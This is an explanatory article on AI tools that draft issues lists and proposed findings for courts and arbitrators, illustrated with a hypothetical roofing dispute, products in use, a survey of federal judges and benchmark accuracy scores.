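# AI-generated issues lists and proposed findings in courts and tribunals

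## What are issues lists and proposed findings, and who writes them?

An issues list sets out the questions that a court, tribunal or arbitrator must answer to decide a case, and it gives the hearing its structure. Proposed findings are draft conclusions on the facts or the law that someone else writes for the decision-maker to adopt, change or reject. Lawyers, judges and judges' assistants have written both for generations. Courts, tribunals and arbitral bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for the same work. The tool reads the case papers, lists the issues and drafts findings, and a person edits the draft and signs the decision.

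A human adjudicator may be a judge, a member of a tribunal (a body that hears one class of dispute, such as claims by employees) or an arbitrator (a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties have agreed to accept).

### From pleadings to decision

In a hypothetical building dispute in England, a roofer sues a homeowner for £18,000, the price of a new roof. The homeowner answers that a text message cut the price to £15,000, and that the roof leaks and will cost £6,000 to repair. The roofer blames a storm for the leak.

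Each side states its claims and defences in documents called pleadings. A claim or defence has elements, which a party must establish for it to succeed. The elements of the roofer's claim are, roughly, a contract, a price, finished work and an unpaid bill. To recover the repair cost, the homeowner must show that the roofer's work fell below the standard the contract required, that the poor work caused the leak, and what the repair will cost.

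An issue is a question of fact or law that the adjudicator must answer to decide the case. Order XIV in India Code's text of *The Code of Civil Procedure, 1908* defines the term with unusual precision. An issue arises when one party affirms a "material proposition of fact or law" and the other denies it. A proposition is material if a plaintiff must allege it to show a right to sue, or a defendant must allege it to make out a defence. This excludes anything both sides admit and any dispute that doesn't bear on an element of the claim or defence, however much the parties care about it. In a homeowner's claim over roofing work, for example, whether the roofer was rude on the telephone is not an issue.

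Whether the roofer agreed to a lower price is a question of fact, while whether that agreement bound the roofer is a question of law. Many questions mix the two, and people draw the line in different places. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems identify disputed issues, uses 430 Chinese civil cases in which legally trained annotators marked the issues. They found about three per case and never more than seven. They labelled roughly 81% as issues of law and 11% as issues of fact, but those shares probably depend a good deal on the labelling scheme, which places many disputes over elements such as fault under law.

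The issues then determine which evidence is relevant. In the *Presidential Guidance* (2014) of the Employment Tribunals (England & Wales), reissued in 2018, disclosure means showing the other side every document relevant to the issues, including those that harm one's own case. The hearing bundle, the file of documents that everyone shares, should contain only documents that are relevant to the issues and that witnesses will mention or be asked about. If a similar rule applied to the roof case, weather records would belong in the bundle because the cause of the leak is in dispute. They would be unnecessary if the parties disagreed only about the text message.

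At the hearing, the adjudicator weighs the evidence on each issue. The burden of proof is one side's duty to prove a point, and that side loses the point if the evidence leaves the adjudicator undecided. In an English civil case, proving something means showing that it is more likely than not. Whoever asserts something must usually prove it, so the homeowner has to prove the price cut and the bad work. The roofer offers the storm as another explanation for the leak, but can win the point without proving that the storm caused it, because the homeowner still has to prove that poor work did.

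The results go into findings. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook*, from the research and education agency of the US federal courts, separates two kinds. A finding of fact states a material fact that the judge accepts as proved. A conclusion of law states a legal principle that the judge holds to apply to those facts. The decision follows from the two together, and in the roof case most of what remains is arithmetic. Suppose the adjudicator deducts any repair cost from the price, and accepts the £6,000 figure if the homeowner proves that bad work caused the leak:

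| | No binding price cut | Binding price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work did not cause the leak | £18,000 | £15,000 |
| Bad work caused the leak | £12,000 | £9,000 |

### A sound list for the roof case

The Punjab and Haryana High Court's *Settlement of Issues*, a set of instructions to trial courts in northern India, sets out rules for drafting a good list. Each issue should put one disputed point as a single question, with the name of the party who bears the burden of proof beside it. Double or alternative questions usually mean that the court has not identified the real dispute, and the High Court calls a question as general as whether the plaintiff is entitled to judgment "meaningless".

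The Singapore Courts' *Form of List of Issues* usefully adds columns for the witnesses and the passages in the pleadings relevant to each issue, and separate tables for the issues the parties agree on, the issues they do not, and undisputed facts.

For the roof case, the undisputed facts are these. The parties made a contract for a new roof at £18,000. The roofer finished the work and later sent the homeowner a text message about the price. The homeowner has paid nothing. The roof leaks. That leaves five issues:

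| | Issue | Homeowner's case | Roofer's case | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the parties agree by text message to reduce the price to £15,000? | Yes | No, the price stayed at £18,000 | Homeowner |
| 2 | If so, did that agreement bind the roofer in law? | Yes | No | Homeowner, for any facts the answer depends on |
| 3 | Did the roofer's work fall below the standard the contract required? | Yes | No | Homeowner |
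| 4 | If so, did the poor work cause the leak? | Yes | No, a storm caused it | Homeowner |
| 5 | If so, what is the reasonable cost of repair? | £6,000 | The homeowner must prove the figure | Homeowner |

Issue 2 is on the list because English law does not enforce every promise to accept less than the agreed price. Issues 3 and 4 are separate because the roofer might have done poor work on one part of the roof while the storm opened a hole in another. The storm appears under the roofer's case rather than as a separate issue, which keeps the burden of proof on the correct party.

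A proposed finding on issue 1 might read:

> 1. The roofer offered by text message to accept £15,000 for the roof, and the homeowner agreed (hearing bundle, page 12; homeowner's witness statement, paragraph 6).

The form follows the advice of the Federal Judicial Center, which recommends numbered paragraphs of one or two short statements and notes that courts may add page references to the testimony. With the reference, the adjudicator can turn to page 12 and accept the finding if the message there shows a clear offer, but should reject it if the roofer wrote only "let me think about 15". Either way, the finding does not resolve issue 2, which needs a conclusion of law.

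### The traditional authors

In English employment tribunals, the judge and the two sides normally discuss the list of issues and agree on it, as Lord Justice Mummery explained in *Parekh v London Borough of Brent*, a 2012 Court of Appeal judgment quoted in Doughty's *List of issues*. Who writes the list depends on who has a lawyer. Before a preliminary hearing, each side completes the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Case Management Agenda* (2025), a form that the two sides should try to agree between themselves. Only parties with legal representation fill in the box for the issues. For everyone else, the judge deals with the issues at the hearing.

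In India, framing the issues is the judge's job. Under Order XIV, the court reads the pleadings, hears the parties or their lawyers, works out where they disagree, and then frames and records the issues on which the right decision appears to depend. The Punjab and Haryana High Court noted that some courts were leaving the framing to the parties' lawyers, and said that this "is illegal and must cease". It added that judges should do the work themselves because a few hours on the pleadings at the outset can save days or weeks of trial.

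Arbitrators have been moving away from the early list. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation in Paris whose court administers arbitrations worldwide, long required a document called the terms of reference near the start of each case. Under the 2021 rules, the arbitrators prepared it, and both they and the parties signed it. It recorded the claims and included a list of issues "unless the arbitral tribunal considers it inappropriate", according to the text reproduced on Lexmea, a website of legal texts. ICC's *Arbitration Rules* (2026) made the whole document optional for arbitrations that begin on or after 1 June 2026, unless the parties have agreed to use an earlier edition.

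By then the detailed list was already in decline. When introducing the change, ICC (2026) reported that tribunals and parties increasingly avoided listing the issues in detail so early, to leave room for the case to develop. In its expedited procedure, where terms of reference were already optional, tribunals had drawn them up in fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 cases. Expedited cases are generally smaller, so the figure is a weak guide to what arbitrators will do in large disputes. It also doesn't show that arbitrators manage without a list of issues, since they can write one later or put it in a procedural order.

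In the US federal courts, magistrate judges write proposed findings on certain matters that a judge refers to them. They are judicial officers who assist the district court. Under the U.S. Code's title on *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, the magistrate judge can hold hearings, then files proposed findings and recommendations and sends a copy to all parties, who have fourteen days to object. The district judge must decide afresh any part to which a party objects, and may accept, reject or modify the rest.

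Lawyers for the parties write proposed findings too. According to the Federal Judicial Center, some US courts require the plaintiff's lawyer to draft them and the defence to respond, while other judges want a separate draft from each side. The judge knows these drafts are partisan, and the court reviews and revises them before adopting anything.

A law clerk, by contrast, works for the judge. Clerks in American courts are often recent law graduates, and they write bench memos, which are internal papers on pending cases. How far a memo goes towards a decision varies from judge to judge. The Federal Judicial Center describes a page or two summarising the facts, the issues and the arguments, with the clerk's own view of the merits only if the judge wants it. *The Trial Court Bench Memorandum* (Skinnion, 2019), a handout on the Georgetown University law school's website, describes a memo much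 closer to a draft judgment, with the question, a brief answer, the facts, the legal analysis and a recommended ruling. Skinnion's model clerk writes that "this court should enforce" a clause, whereas a lawyer in private practice might write that a court "will likely" uphold it.

### How a list or draft can sway the adjudicator

Psychologists have names for three ways in which such texts can affect a decision.

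- A framing effect is a change in a decision caused by how someone puts the question, with the facts unchanged, as when an adjudicator finds for the homeowner if the question is "Did poor work cause the leak?" but for the roofer if it is "Did the storm cause the leak?"
- Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or answer on the judgement that follows, so that an adjudicator who first reads "£6,000" in a draft may award close to £6,000 for the repair even though better evidence points to £3,500.
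- Automation bias is accepting a machine's output where one's own check would have shown it wrong, for example by adopting an AI tool's finding that the roofer agreed to £15,000 without opening the text message, in which the roofer only promised to think about it.

Framing and anchoring can arise from a human's draft as easily as from a machine's, and neither requires a mistake in the draft, whereas automation bias does. A careful reader who checked the draft against the papers would catch the error about the text message, but would not learn from that check that a differently worded question might have led to another answer.

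### What a language model does

The new drafting tools rely on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The model writes its reply in small pieces, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next, given the instructions, the documents and what it has written so far. If a court gives it the roofer's claim and the homeowner's defence and tells it to list the issues, it can produce numbered questions much like those above. *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals*, a consultation paper from the Victorian Law Reform Commission in Australia, warns that such systems predict text but cannot verify that it is true. Many tools now search a store of documents for relevant passages and give them to the model before it writes, a step called retrieval, and some run further checks on the draft. These steps help only if the right document reaches the model.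 If the model doesn't have the text message, it may still write a confident sentence about what the roofer agreed to in it.

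## Which tools now write them, and for which courts and tribunals?

In the United States, courts are trying tools from a start-up and two large legal publishers, and an arbitration body has built its own. Some courts use the tools only for research memos, while others are testing them on draft rulings. The arbitration tool produces a draft award from the parties' documents.

### Learned Hand in state courts

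Learned Hand, an American company founded in 2024, makes AI software only for courts. Its main product helps judges and their staff prepare rulings on motions. A motion is a party's request for a ruling on a particular point, such as whether a claim should go to trial.

Court staff upload the case papers to Learned Hand or connect it to the court's case management system. According to Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, the tool extracts the relevant facts, identifies the disputed issues and organises both sides' arguments. It writes an analysis and a first draft of a research memo or proposed order, with links to the sources. Users can select a statement to see the source passage, ask follow-up questions and edit the draft. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the tool runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

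The analysis follows the legal test for each type of motion, so the issues depend on the motion. Suppose the roof case were in an American court and the roofer asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge would decide whether the evidence leaves a genuine dispute about whether poor work caused the leak. If it does, a trial would have to settle that dispute.

The Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract for Learned Hand's software in 2025. According to the company's announcement, users in an earlier pilot compared the software's output with the court's own work from past cases (Learned Hand, 2025). The announcement did not include the results. By March 2026, the company also claimed that trial courts in ten states were using the software, which could mean whole courts or single judges.

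The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, began a pilot of an AI tool in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys, staff lawyers who do much of a law clerk's work, use it to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A California judge can give the parties a tentative ruling before a hearing and change it after hearing their arguments. The pilot is due to last a year and covers only certain civil motions for now (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*).

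It is unclear whether the judges have used the tool on cases they had not yet decided. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing takes place outside live cases, on motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months or even years from putting such a tool into service. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and Learned Hand's March announcement described help for judges as they "prepare for and manage cases before them", which sounds like work on current cases. With a decided motion, testers can compare the tool's draft with a human ruling, but they can't see how a judge who is still undecided would respond to the draft.

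The court's account of the tool's role has shifted too. In March its executive officer, David Slayton, said any exploration of AI was limited to "administrative or research support". By May he was telling CalMatters that the judges were using the tool to help with tentative rulings. A draft ruling is hard to describe as research support, even if the judge rewrites it. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge who opposes the project, quotes the company's website as offering a "first draft" of the ruling or order.

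The parties may never learn that a court used the tool in their case. The AI policies of the Los Angeles and Riverside County courts require them to disclose the use of generative AI only if it wrote the entire document, so a draft that a judge has edited would seem to be exempt. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew of any testing on their cases.

Riverside's project is much smaller. Its $10,000 agreement gives seven attorneys in the civil and probate divisions access to the tool (probate concerns wills and the estates of people who have died). They mainly use it to draft research memos for judges. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, said nobody there is using it to draft tentative rulings. A research memo can still influence a judge, especially if it recommends an outcome, but the judge or an attorney has to write the ruling separately.

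Both courts have discussed wider uses. The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. The criminal work could include motions to suppress evidence, which determine what the prosecution may use at trial, and convicted people's requests for relief. One judge told CalMatters that court leaders had said the tool might be used on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The tool would draft tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward. Slayton and Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's chief executive, denied any plan for this use. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it but said that no such work had begun.

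In Riverside, Klapper suggested starting with a common civil motion and asked which motions gave staff the most trouble. A court executive named disputes over lawyers' fees and over the exchange of evidence. For criminal cases, the court proposed those with the largest paper records, including challenges to death sentences. Software could save the most reading time in cases with long records, but a judge would also need the most time to check a draft against those records.

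The Los Angeles court says it reviews the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and neutral writing. It has not described in detail what result would justify extending the tool to criminal or family cases. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported in May 2026.

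Florida's 14th Circuit Court is less cautious about live cases. Its chief judge, Christopher Patterson, told Wu that the court was testing AI tools on both old and active cases, and that judges can build on a draft with further facts, case law and findings. He called the early results very positive but gave no figures.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers private arbitrations, offers an "AI arbitrator" that drafts the award, the arbitrator's final decision, for a human arbitrator to revise and issue. It launched on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It handles construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone. The AAA trained it on past construction awards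 and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

Each side first submits a statement of its position, its evidence and the legal authorities it relies on. The steps that follow come from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the product's web page:

| Step | What the tool writes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and law | The parties, who can confirm or edit them |
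| 2 | Summaries of the case, the claims, each side's position and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| 3 | Further summaries of the key issues | The arbitrator, who can edit them |
| 4 | An analysis of those issues | The arbitrator, who can give the tool feedback |
| 5 | A draft award | The arbitrator, who revises it and issues the final award |

The first two steps are party checks, in which both sides see the tool's summary or issues list and can correct it before the decision. If the roof dispute went through this system, the homeowner could correct a summary at step 1 that left out the text message about the price. At step 2, the homeowner could object to the key issue "Did a storm cause the leak?", since that wording might suggest that someone has to prove a storm caused it.

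The parties seem to lose some control between those steps. They can edit the summaries of their own material, but the association's detailed answers mention only "feedback" on the key issues, for the arbitrator to consider. A shorter outline on the same page says that parties can "validate or edit" the case analysis. The detailed version is probably more reliable, because it also says that the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the tool misread the text message at step 4 and the arbitrator missed the mistake, the homeowner would first learn of it from the final award.

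The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated October 2025, described a simpler process shortly before the launch. The parties checked the summaries of their submissions, the tool analysed the case and drafted an award, and the human arbitrator reviewed the work only after that. In the newer account, the parties also see the key issues, and the arbitrator is involved before the award is drafted. An arbitrator who corrects the issues at step 3 can change what the tool analyses, instead of having to work backwards from a finished award to find a missing question.

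Few parties, if any, had completed the process by the spring of 2026. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article from the large American law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that the tool had not produced its first award as of March. The association advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of at least 35%. Those figures can't have come from completed cases under the new service, because the association was already giving them in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing.

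The association also estimated, in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. That would be a reduction of 40–50%, about twice the advertised improvement. The two figures may measure different things, and neither yet reflects what parties have experienced.

The association planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, and expects it eventually to cover consumer and employment law. Those cases often set an individual against a company, and they can depend on whether a witness is telling the truth, a question the current documents-only format avoids. The association has already released a spin-off, the Resolution Simulator, which parties can use before a case is filed to see how an arbitrator might analyse their dispute. Its output is not binding and is meant for the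 parties' own planning.

By contrast, ADR Services, a Californian arbitration provider with which Kralik is affiliated, has a policy that its arbitrators will not delegate factual findings, legal conclusions or the drafting of awards to AI.

### Products from the legal publishers

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell legal databases to courts, so they can add drafting tools to services that many judges know. About a dozen of the 51 California trial courts that answered CalMatters' requests for records said they were using AI tools from these two companies or Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. The answers didn't show how many of those courts use the tools to draft rulings.

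With LexisNexis's Judicial Workflow, the judge uploads the case files and the system returns a list of the key facts and legal issues, which the judge can edit. The system then writes a full draft opinion from the approved list and material from the LexisNexis database. The legal news site Above the Law described the product in 2025, when LexisNexis expected to release it that autumn. Company representatives said that judges found the drafts typically as good as their clerks' work and sometimes better, but they offered no test to support this.

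Editing the list lets the judge catch a mistake early, but the draft opinion also depends on that editing. In the roof case, if the judge didn't notice that the list lacked issue 2, whether the price cut legally bound the roofer, the judge might receive a polished opinion that relied on the text message to reach £15,000 without addressing that issue.

Thomson Reuters' *Stay informed* describes ready-made prompts and workflows for judges in CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI assistant, which divide the work into smaller tasks. One drafts the section of an opinion that sets out the facts. Others prepare a judge for a hearing by identifying the key issues, competing positions and open questions, or help screen petitions. Another standardises the written arguments of people without a lawyer. The company says that the tools link their citations to sources and leave the decision to the judge. Drafting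 a fact section still involves choosing which facts to include, even though it leaves the outcome open.

Judges can also set up a similar process themselves. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu about uploading the filings to an AI tool before a hearing to get a timeline and a summary of the parties' claims. Rodriguez may also ask the tool for questions to put to the lawyers or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law that Rodriguez knows well, the tool sometimes drafts the ruling, but only after the judge has decided the outcome. A tentative ruling from Learned Hand, by contrast, may reach the judge before that decision.

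### How many federal judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which Rodriguez co-wrote, gives the first good estimate of how common this is in the federal courts. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving federal judges, keeping bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in proportion. They received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%.

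Some 61.6% of those judges had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used was the AI research service in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, which 38.4% had tried. ChatGPT followed at 28.6%. When the researchers asked what the judges used AI for, the answers were mostly some distance from drafting a decision:

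| Use in judicial work | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% who drafted orders, opinions or other filed documents with AI amount to two people, so the true share among all federal judges could be several times higher or close to zero. The survey options didn't include identifying the issues in a case, so a judge who used AI for that might have ticked document review or nothing.

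The headline figure is also less certain than it looks. Asked how they used AI, 51% of the judges said they didn't use it in their work, but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools. Between about half and 62% of the respondents were users, depending on how one counts those fifteen. The margin of error for the full sample is about nine percentage points, which covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not any difference between the judges who replied and the 390 who didn't. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, while some users may have preferred to keep quiet.

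Jaitley and colleagues did not survey state court judges, who make up most of the American judiciary. Their survey is therefore a poor guide to the market for Learned Hand, which works with state courts. The replies also predate the Los Angeles pilot.

Judges may know less than they think about AI use in their own offices. They reported more research with AI by their clerks and other staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and a few said they didn't know whether their staff used it. About a fifth formally prohibited it, and roughly a quarter had no official policy. Two federal judges had to correct documents in 2025 that contained non-existent cases and false quotations. Wu reported that they attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

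## How does a tool turn case papers into issues and draft findings, and how accurate is it?

The companies that sell these tools publish little about how they work, but researchers have described similar systems in enough detail to show how one could process the roof case. The steps below combine several of those systems. A real tool may do some of these steps with a single instruction to the language model, and a current model could probably process a file as short as the roof case all at once.

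### From scanned pages to a list of issues

The roofer's claim may reach the court as searchable text, but the message about the price is likely to be a photograph of a phone screen. Optical character recognition (OCR) must first convert the writing in the picture into text. The Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez (2025) notes in *Judging AI* that many documents in the US federal courts' filing system have never gone through OCR, so a word search misses them.

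The tool then splits the file into searchable pieces. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe a tool they developed with the Los Angeles court to check debt claims that the defendant has not answered. It splits the file at page boundaries, which keeps tables and headings with the text around them. It converts each page into a list of numbers that represents the page's meaning, and does the same with a question. It then gives the language model the pages closest in meaning to the question, four at a time for some questions and ten for others.

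With this kind of search, a question about an agreed price cut could turn up page 12 of the roof bundle even if the message there said only "call it 15 and we're done". But a page boundary can split an exchange. If the roofer's offer is at the foot of page 12 and the homeowner's reply is at the top of page 13, the search might return only the offer.

Next, the model lists what each side asserts. It has to attribute each assertion to the correct side because later steps rely on that. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that extracts the agreed facts, the points of disagreement, and each side's demands and arguments, then suggests which side has the stronger case. In one insurance dispute, its summary listed a statement that the driver had a valid licence as one of the insurer's arguments, although it helped the customer. The model rated that argument as weak,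 and the tool then picked the wrong side as having the stronger case.

The tool can then pair each assertion with the other side's answer:

| Assertion | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roofer: the contract price was £18,000 | Homeowner admits it | Undisputed fact |
| Roofer: the work is finished | Homeowner admits it | Undisputed fact |
| Homeowner: a text message cut the price to £15,000 | Roofer denies agreeing, and says that any agreement was not binding | Issues 1 and 2 |
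| Homeowner: the work was poor | Roofer denies it | Issue 3 |
| Homeowner: the poor work caused the leak | Roofer denies it and blames a storm | Issue 4 |
| Homeowner: the repair will cost £6,000 | Roofer asks for proof | Issue 5 |

Admissions and denials are fairly easy to sort. Silence is harder, because court rules differ on whether a party who doesn't answer an assertion has admitted it. One answer can also raise two issues, as the roofer's reply about the text message does. A tool that wrote one question for each row of the table would miss issue 2.

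Finally, the model writes the questions, merges duplicates and puts them in order. Issue 2 comes after issue 1 because it arises only if the parties agreed on a lower price. At this stage a tool may retrieve standard questions for the type of claim, as a judge might look at the list from a similar case.

### Writing a finding from quotations

The simplest way to get a draft finding is to give the model the documents and ask for a finding with page references. The references may look convincing without supporting the sentence. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order of work. In their method, the model first selects exact passages from the documents, then groups the passages that belong in the same sentence, and only then writes, one sentence at a time. The Los Angeles tool uses a version of this method. On issue 1 of the roof case it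 would run roughly as follows:

1. The search returns the pages about the price.
2. The language model copies out the passages that bear on whether the parties agreed to £15,000.
3. Ordinary matching software looks for each passage in the original file. If the model has produced "I accept £15,000" and no page contains those words, the software discards the passage.
4. The model writes the finding from the remaining passages, with a link to each one.

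The third step protects the adjudicator from invented quotations, but much less from misreadings. Suppose the roofer's "let me think about 15" and the homeowner's "15 it is then, thanks" both pass the check. The quotations are real, but the model could still write that the parties agreed. The check also wouldn't help if the roofer had later written "no, 18 as we said" and the model had not selected that message at step 2.

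Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method on general texts rather than court papers, with mixed results. When Google's Gemini model answered questions and added citations as it wrote, an automatic checker judged that the citations supported 49.8% of its sentences. Selecting the passages first raised the figure to 78.7%, and a version that planned and wrote the sentences together raised it to 89.3%. In summaries of several documents, however, selecting the passages first lowered the figure from 88.7% to 79.5%, and the combined version lowered it to 72.8%.

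The ordinary method may have had an advantage in the summaries because it cited far more text, and a long extract is more likely to contain some support. Its citations averaged about 844 tokens (words or parts of words) per sentence, against 93 and 75 for the two versions of the new method. But Slobodkin and colleagues estimate that the new method's shorter citations cut the work of checking by more than half, which probably matters more to a judge with a long bundle than a few points on an automatic score.

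A later study, *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), found that 95–100% of citations were accurate when the system chose its quotations before writing. Systems that added citations afterwards did significantly worse. But as the wording moved further from the sources, more of the text lacked an adequate citation. A draft finding that the roofer sent a certain message can stay close to the quotation, but a finding that the two sides changed their contract goes further, since they are unlikely to have written that explicitly in any message.

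### Precision, recall and F1

To measure the accuracy of an issues list, researchers compare it with a list that experts have prepared. Suppose the roofer concedes that £6,000 is a reasonable repair cost, so that only issues 1 to 4 remain in the roof case. The tool proposes five:

| Correct list | Tool's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parties agree by text message to reduce the price to £15,000? | Did the two sides settle on £15,000 by text? | Match |
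| If so, did that agreement bind the roofer in law? | | Missed |
| Did the roofer's work fall below the required standard? | Was the roofer's work substandard? | Match |
| If so, did the poor work cause the leak? | Did the substandard work let the water in? | Match |
| | Did the roofer finish the work? | Extra: both sides admit it |
| | What price must the homeowner pay? | Extra: too general |

Precision is the share of the tool's issues that are correct, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the correct issues that the tool found, 3 out of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1:

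F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a tool can't get a good score by listing every question it can think of. But very different lists can have the same F1. All of these score 0.67 against the four correct issues:

| Issues proposed | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
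| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A judge would probably prefer the list of eight, because crossing out four unnecessary questions takes a minute or two, whereas finding a missing one means going back to the pleadings. F1 also gives every issue the same weight, so missing issue 2 lowers the tool's score no more than missing any other issue, even though £3,000 may depend on it.

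### Finding issues in the pleadings

In LexIssue, the benchmark of 430 Chinese civil cases mentioned earlier, a model reads the claim and the defence and writes the issues. Its score is the average F1 against 1,303 issues that legal experts identified. Xie and colleagues tested each model in three ways: with the basic task, with added definitions and instructions on legal reasoning, and with standard issues retrieved from a bank.

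| Model | Basic task | With legal instructions | With retrieved standard issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 0.701 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.634 |
| LegalOne-R1, a small model trained for legal work | 0.417 | 0.403 | 0.424 |

If a case has three issues and the tool proposes three, a score of 0.542 means it gets between one and two right on average, and a score of 0.715 means about two. A list that accurate would be a useful start for a judge who knows the file, but a poor substitute for reading it. Xie and colleagues report only the combined score, so it isn't clear whether the models mostly left issues out or mostly added wrong ones.

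The bank holds 441 standard issues for 27 types of claim. Experts compiled it from legal essays, court reports, practical guides and a sample of 100 judgments for each type. For every case, software picked the five entries most relevant to the pleadings and gave them to the model. These examples helped GPT-5.2 substantially and Gemini-3-Flash only slightly. The extra legal instructions made GPT-5.2 perform worse. The examples may have shown the model how broadly Chinese lawyers usually state an issue, which is hard to convey in a definition. If so, some of the gain comes from wording the issues as the experts do rather than from identifying more of them.

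### Naming an issue's legal role

Xie and colleagues also asked the models to classify each issue. The classification has three levels. The broadest separates law, fact, mixtures of the two, and procedure. Below that, the model must say whether a legal or mixed issue concerns an element of the claim, a legal consequence or a defence. The narrowest level gives its exact role, such as fault or causation. These scores cover only the issues that the model had already identified correctly:

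| Level of detail | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Broad type | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Type and function | 0.707 | 0.709 |
| Full classification | 0.513 | 0.550 |

GPT-5.2's score therefore fell from 0.971 to 0.513 because the model often failed to identify what part a correctly described dispute played in the legal argument, not because it missed issues. The 0.971 also overstates the model's ability. Most of the issues in LexIssue are issues of law, so a model that always answered "law" would be right most of the time.

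LexIssue does not test whether a model can assign the burden of proof, but a mistake about an issue's role could easily lead to a mistake about the burden. In the roof case, a tool might identify the dispute about the storm and classify it as a defence. An adjudicator who relied on that label might wrongly expect the roofer to prove that the storm caused the leak.

### How far to trust the LexIssue scores

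The marking is imperfect. A language model decides whether each proposed issue matches one on the experts' list, because two people can word the same issue differently. In a check against human experts, it was right about 85% of the time about whether a pair matched. Its instructions are also strict. In one example from them, the experts' issue is whether the claimant was working as the defendants' unpaid helper. The proposed issue is whether the accident happened while the claimant was hauling sand as a helper or while they were all gathering reeds together. This pair scores 2 out of 10 because the proposed issue concerns a background fact instead of the legal relationship, though a judge might find it more useful than that score suggests.

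Two of the experts worked separately on the same 40 cases and agreed only partly, scoring 0.687 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of what counts as a model's error is therefore probably a point on which competent lawyers could disagree.

A deeper problem is that the pleadings are reconstructions. Real claims and defences are hard to obtain in large numbers, so Xie and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rebuild them from the judge's summary of each side's case in the published judgment. The experts could then see the judge's reasoning and decision when they prepared the correct list.

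Suppose the judge in the roof case overlooked the roofer's argument that the price cut was not binding, and left it out of the judgment. The rebuilt defence would not contain the argument, and the experts' list very likely wouldn't either, so a tool that missed issue 2 could still get full marks. LexIssue measures how well a model recovers the issues that a judge dealt with, but it can't show whether the model would catch one that the judge missed, which is a large part of what an adjudicator might want from a second reader.

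The rebuilt pleadings probably also make the task easier because a judge has already removed the repetition and irrelevant grievances that fill many real pleadings. But only the experts knew how each case had ended. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### When the model already has the facts

*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on a different task. The benchmark contains 3,462 Chinese judgments, 1,650 of them civil. The model receives the opening details of the case, the claims and defences, and the court's findings of fact, then writes the court's reasoning and decision. Another language model extracts the issues from this draft and from the real judgment, and compares the two lists. On civil issues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.761 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 0.826.

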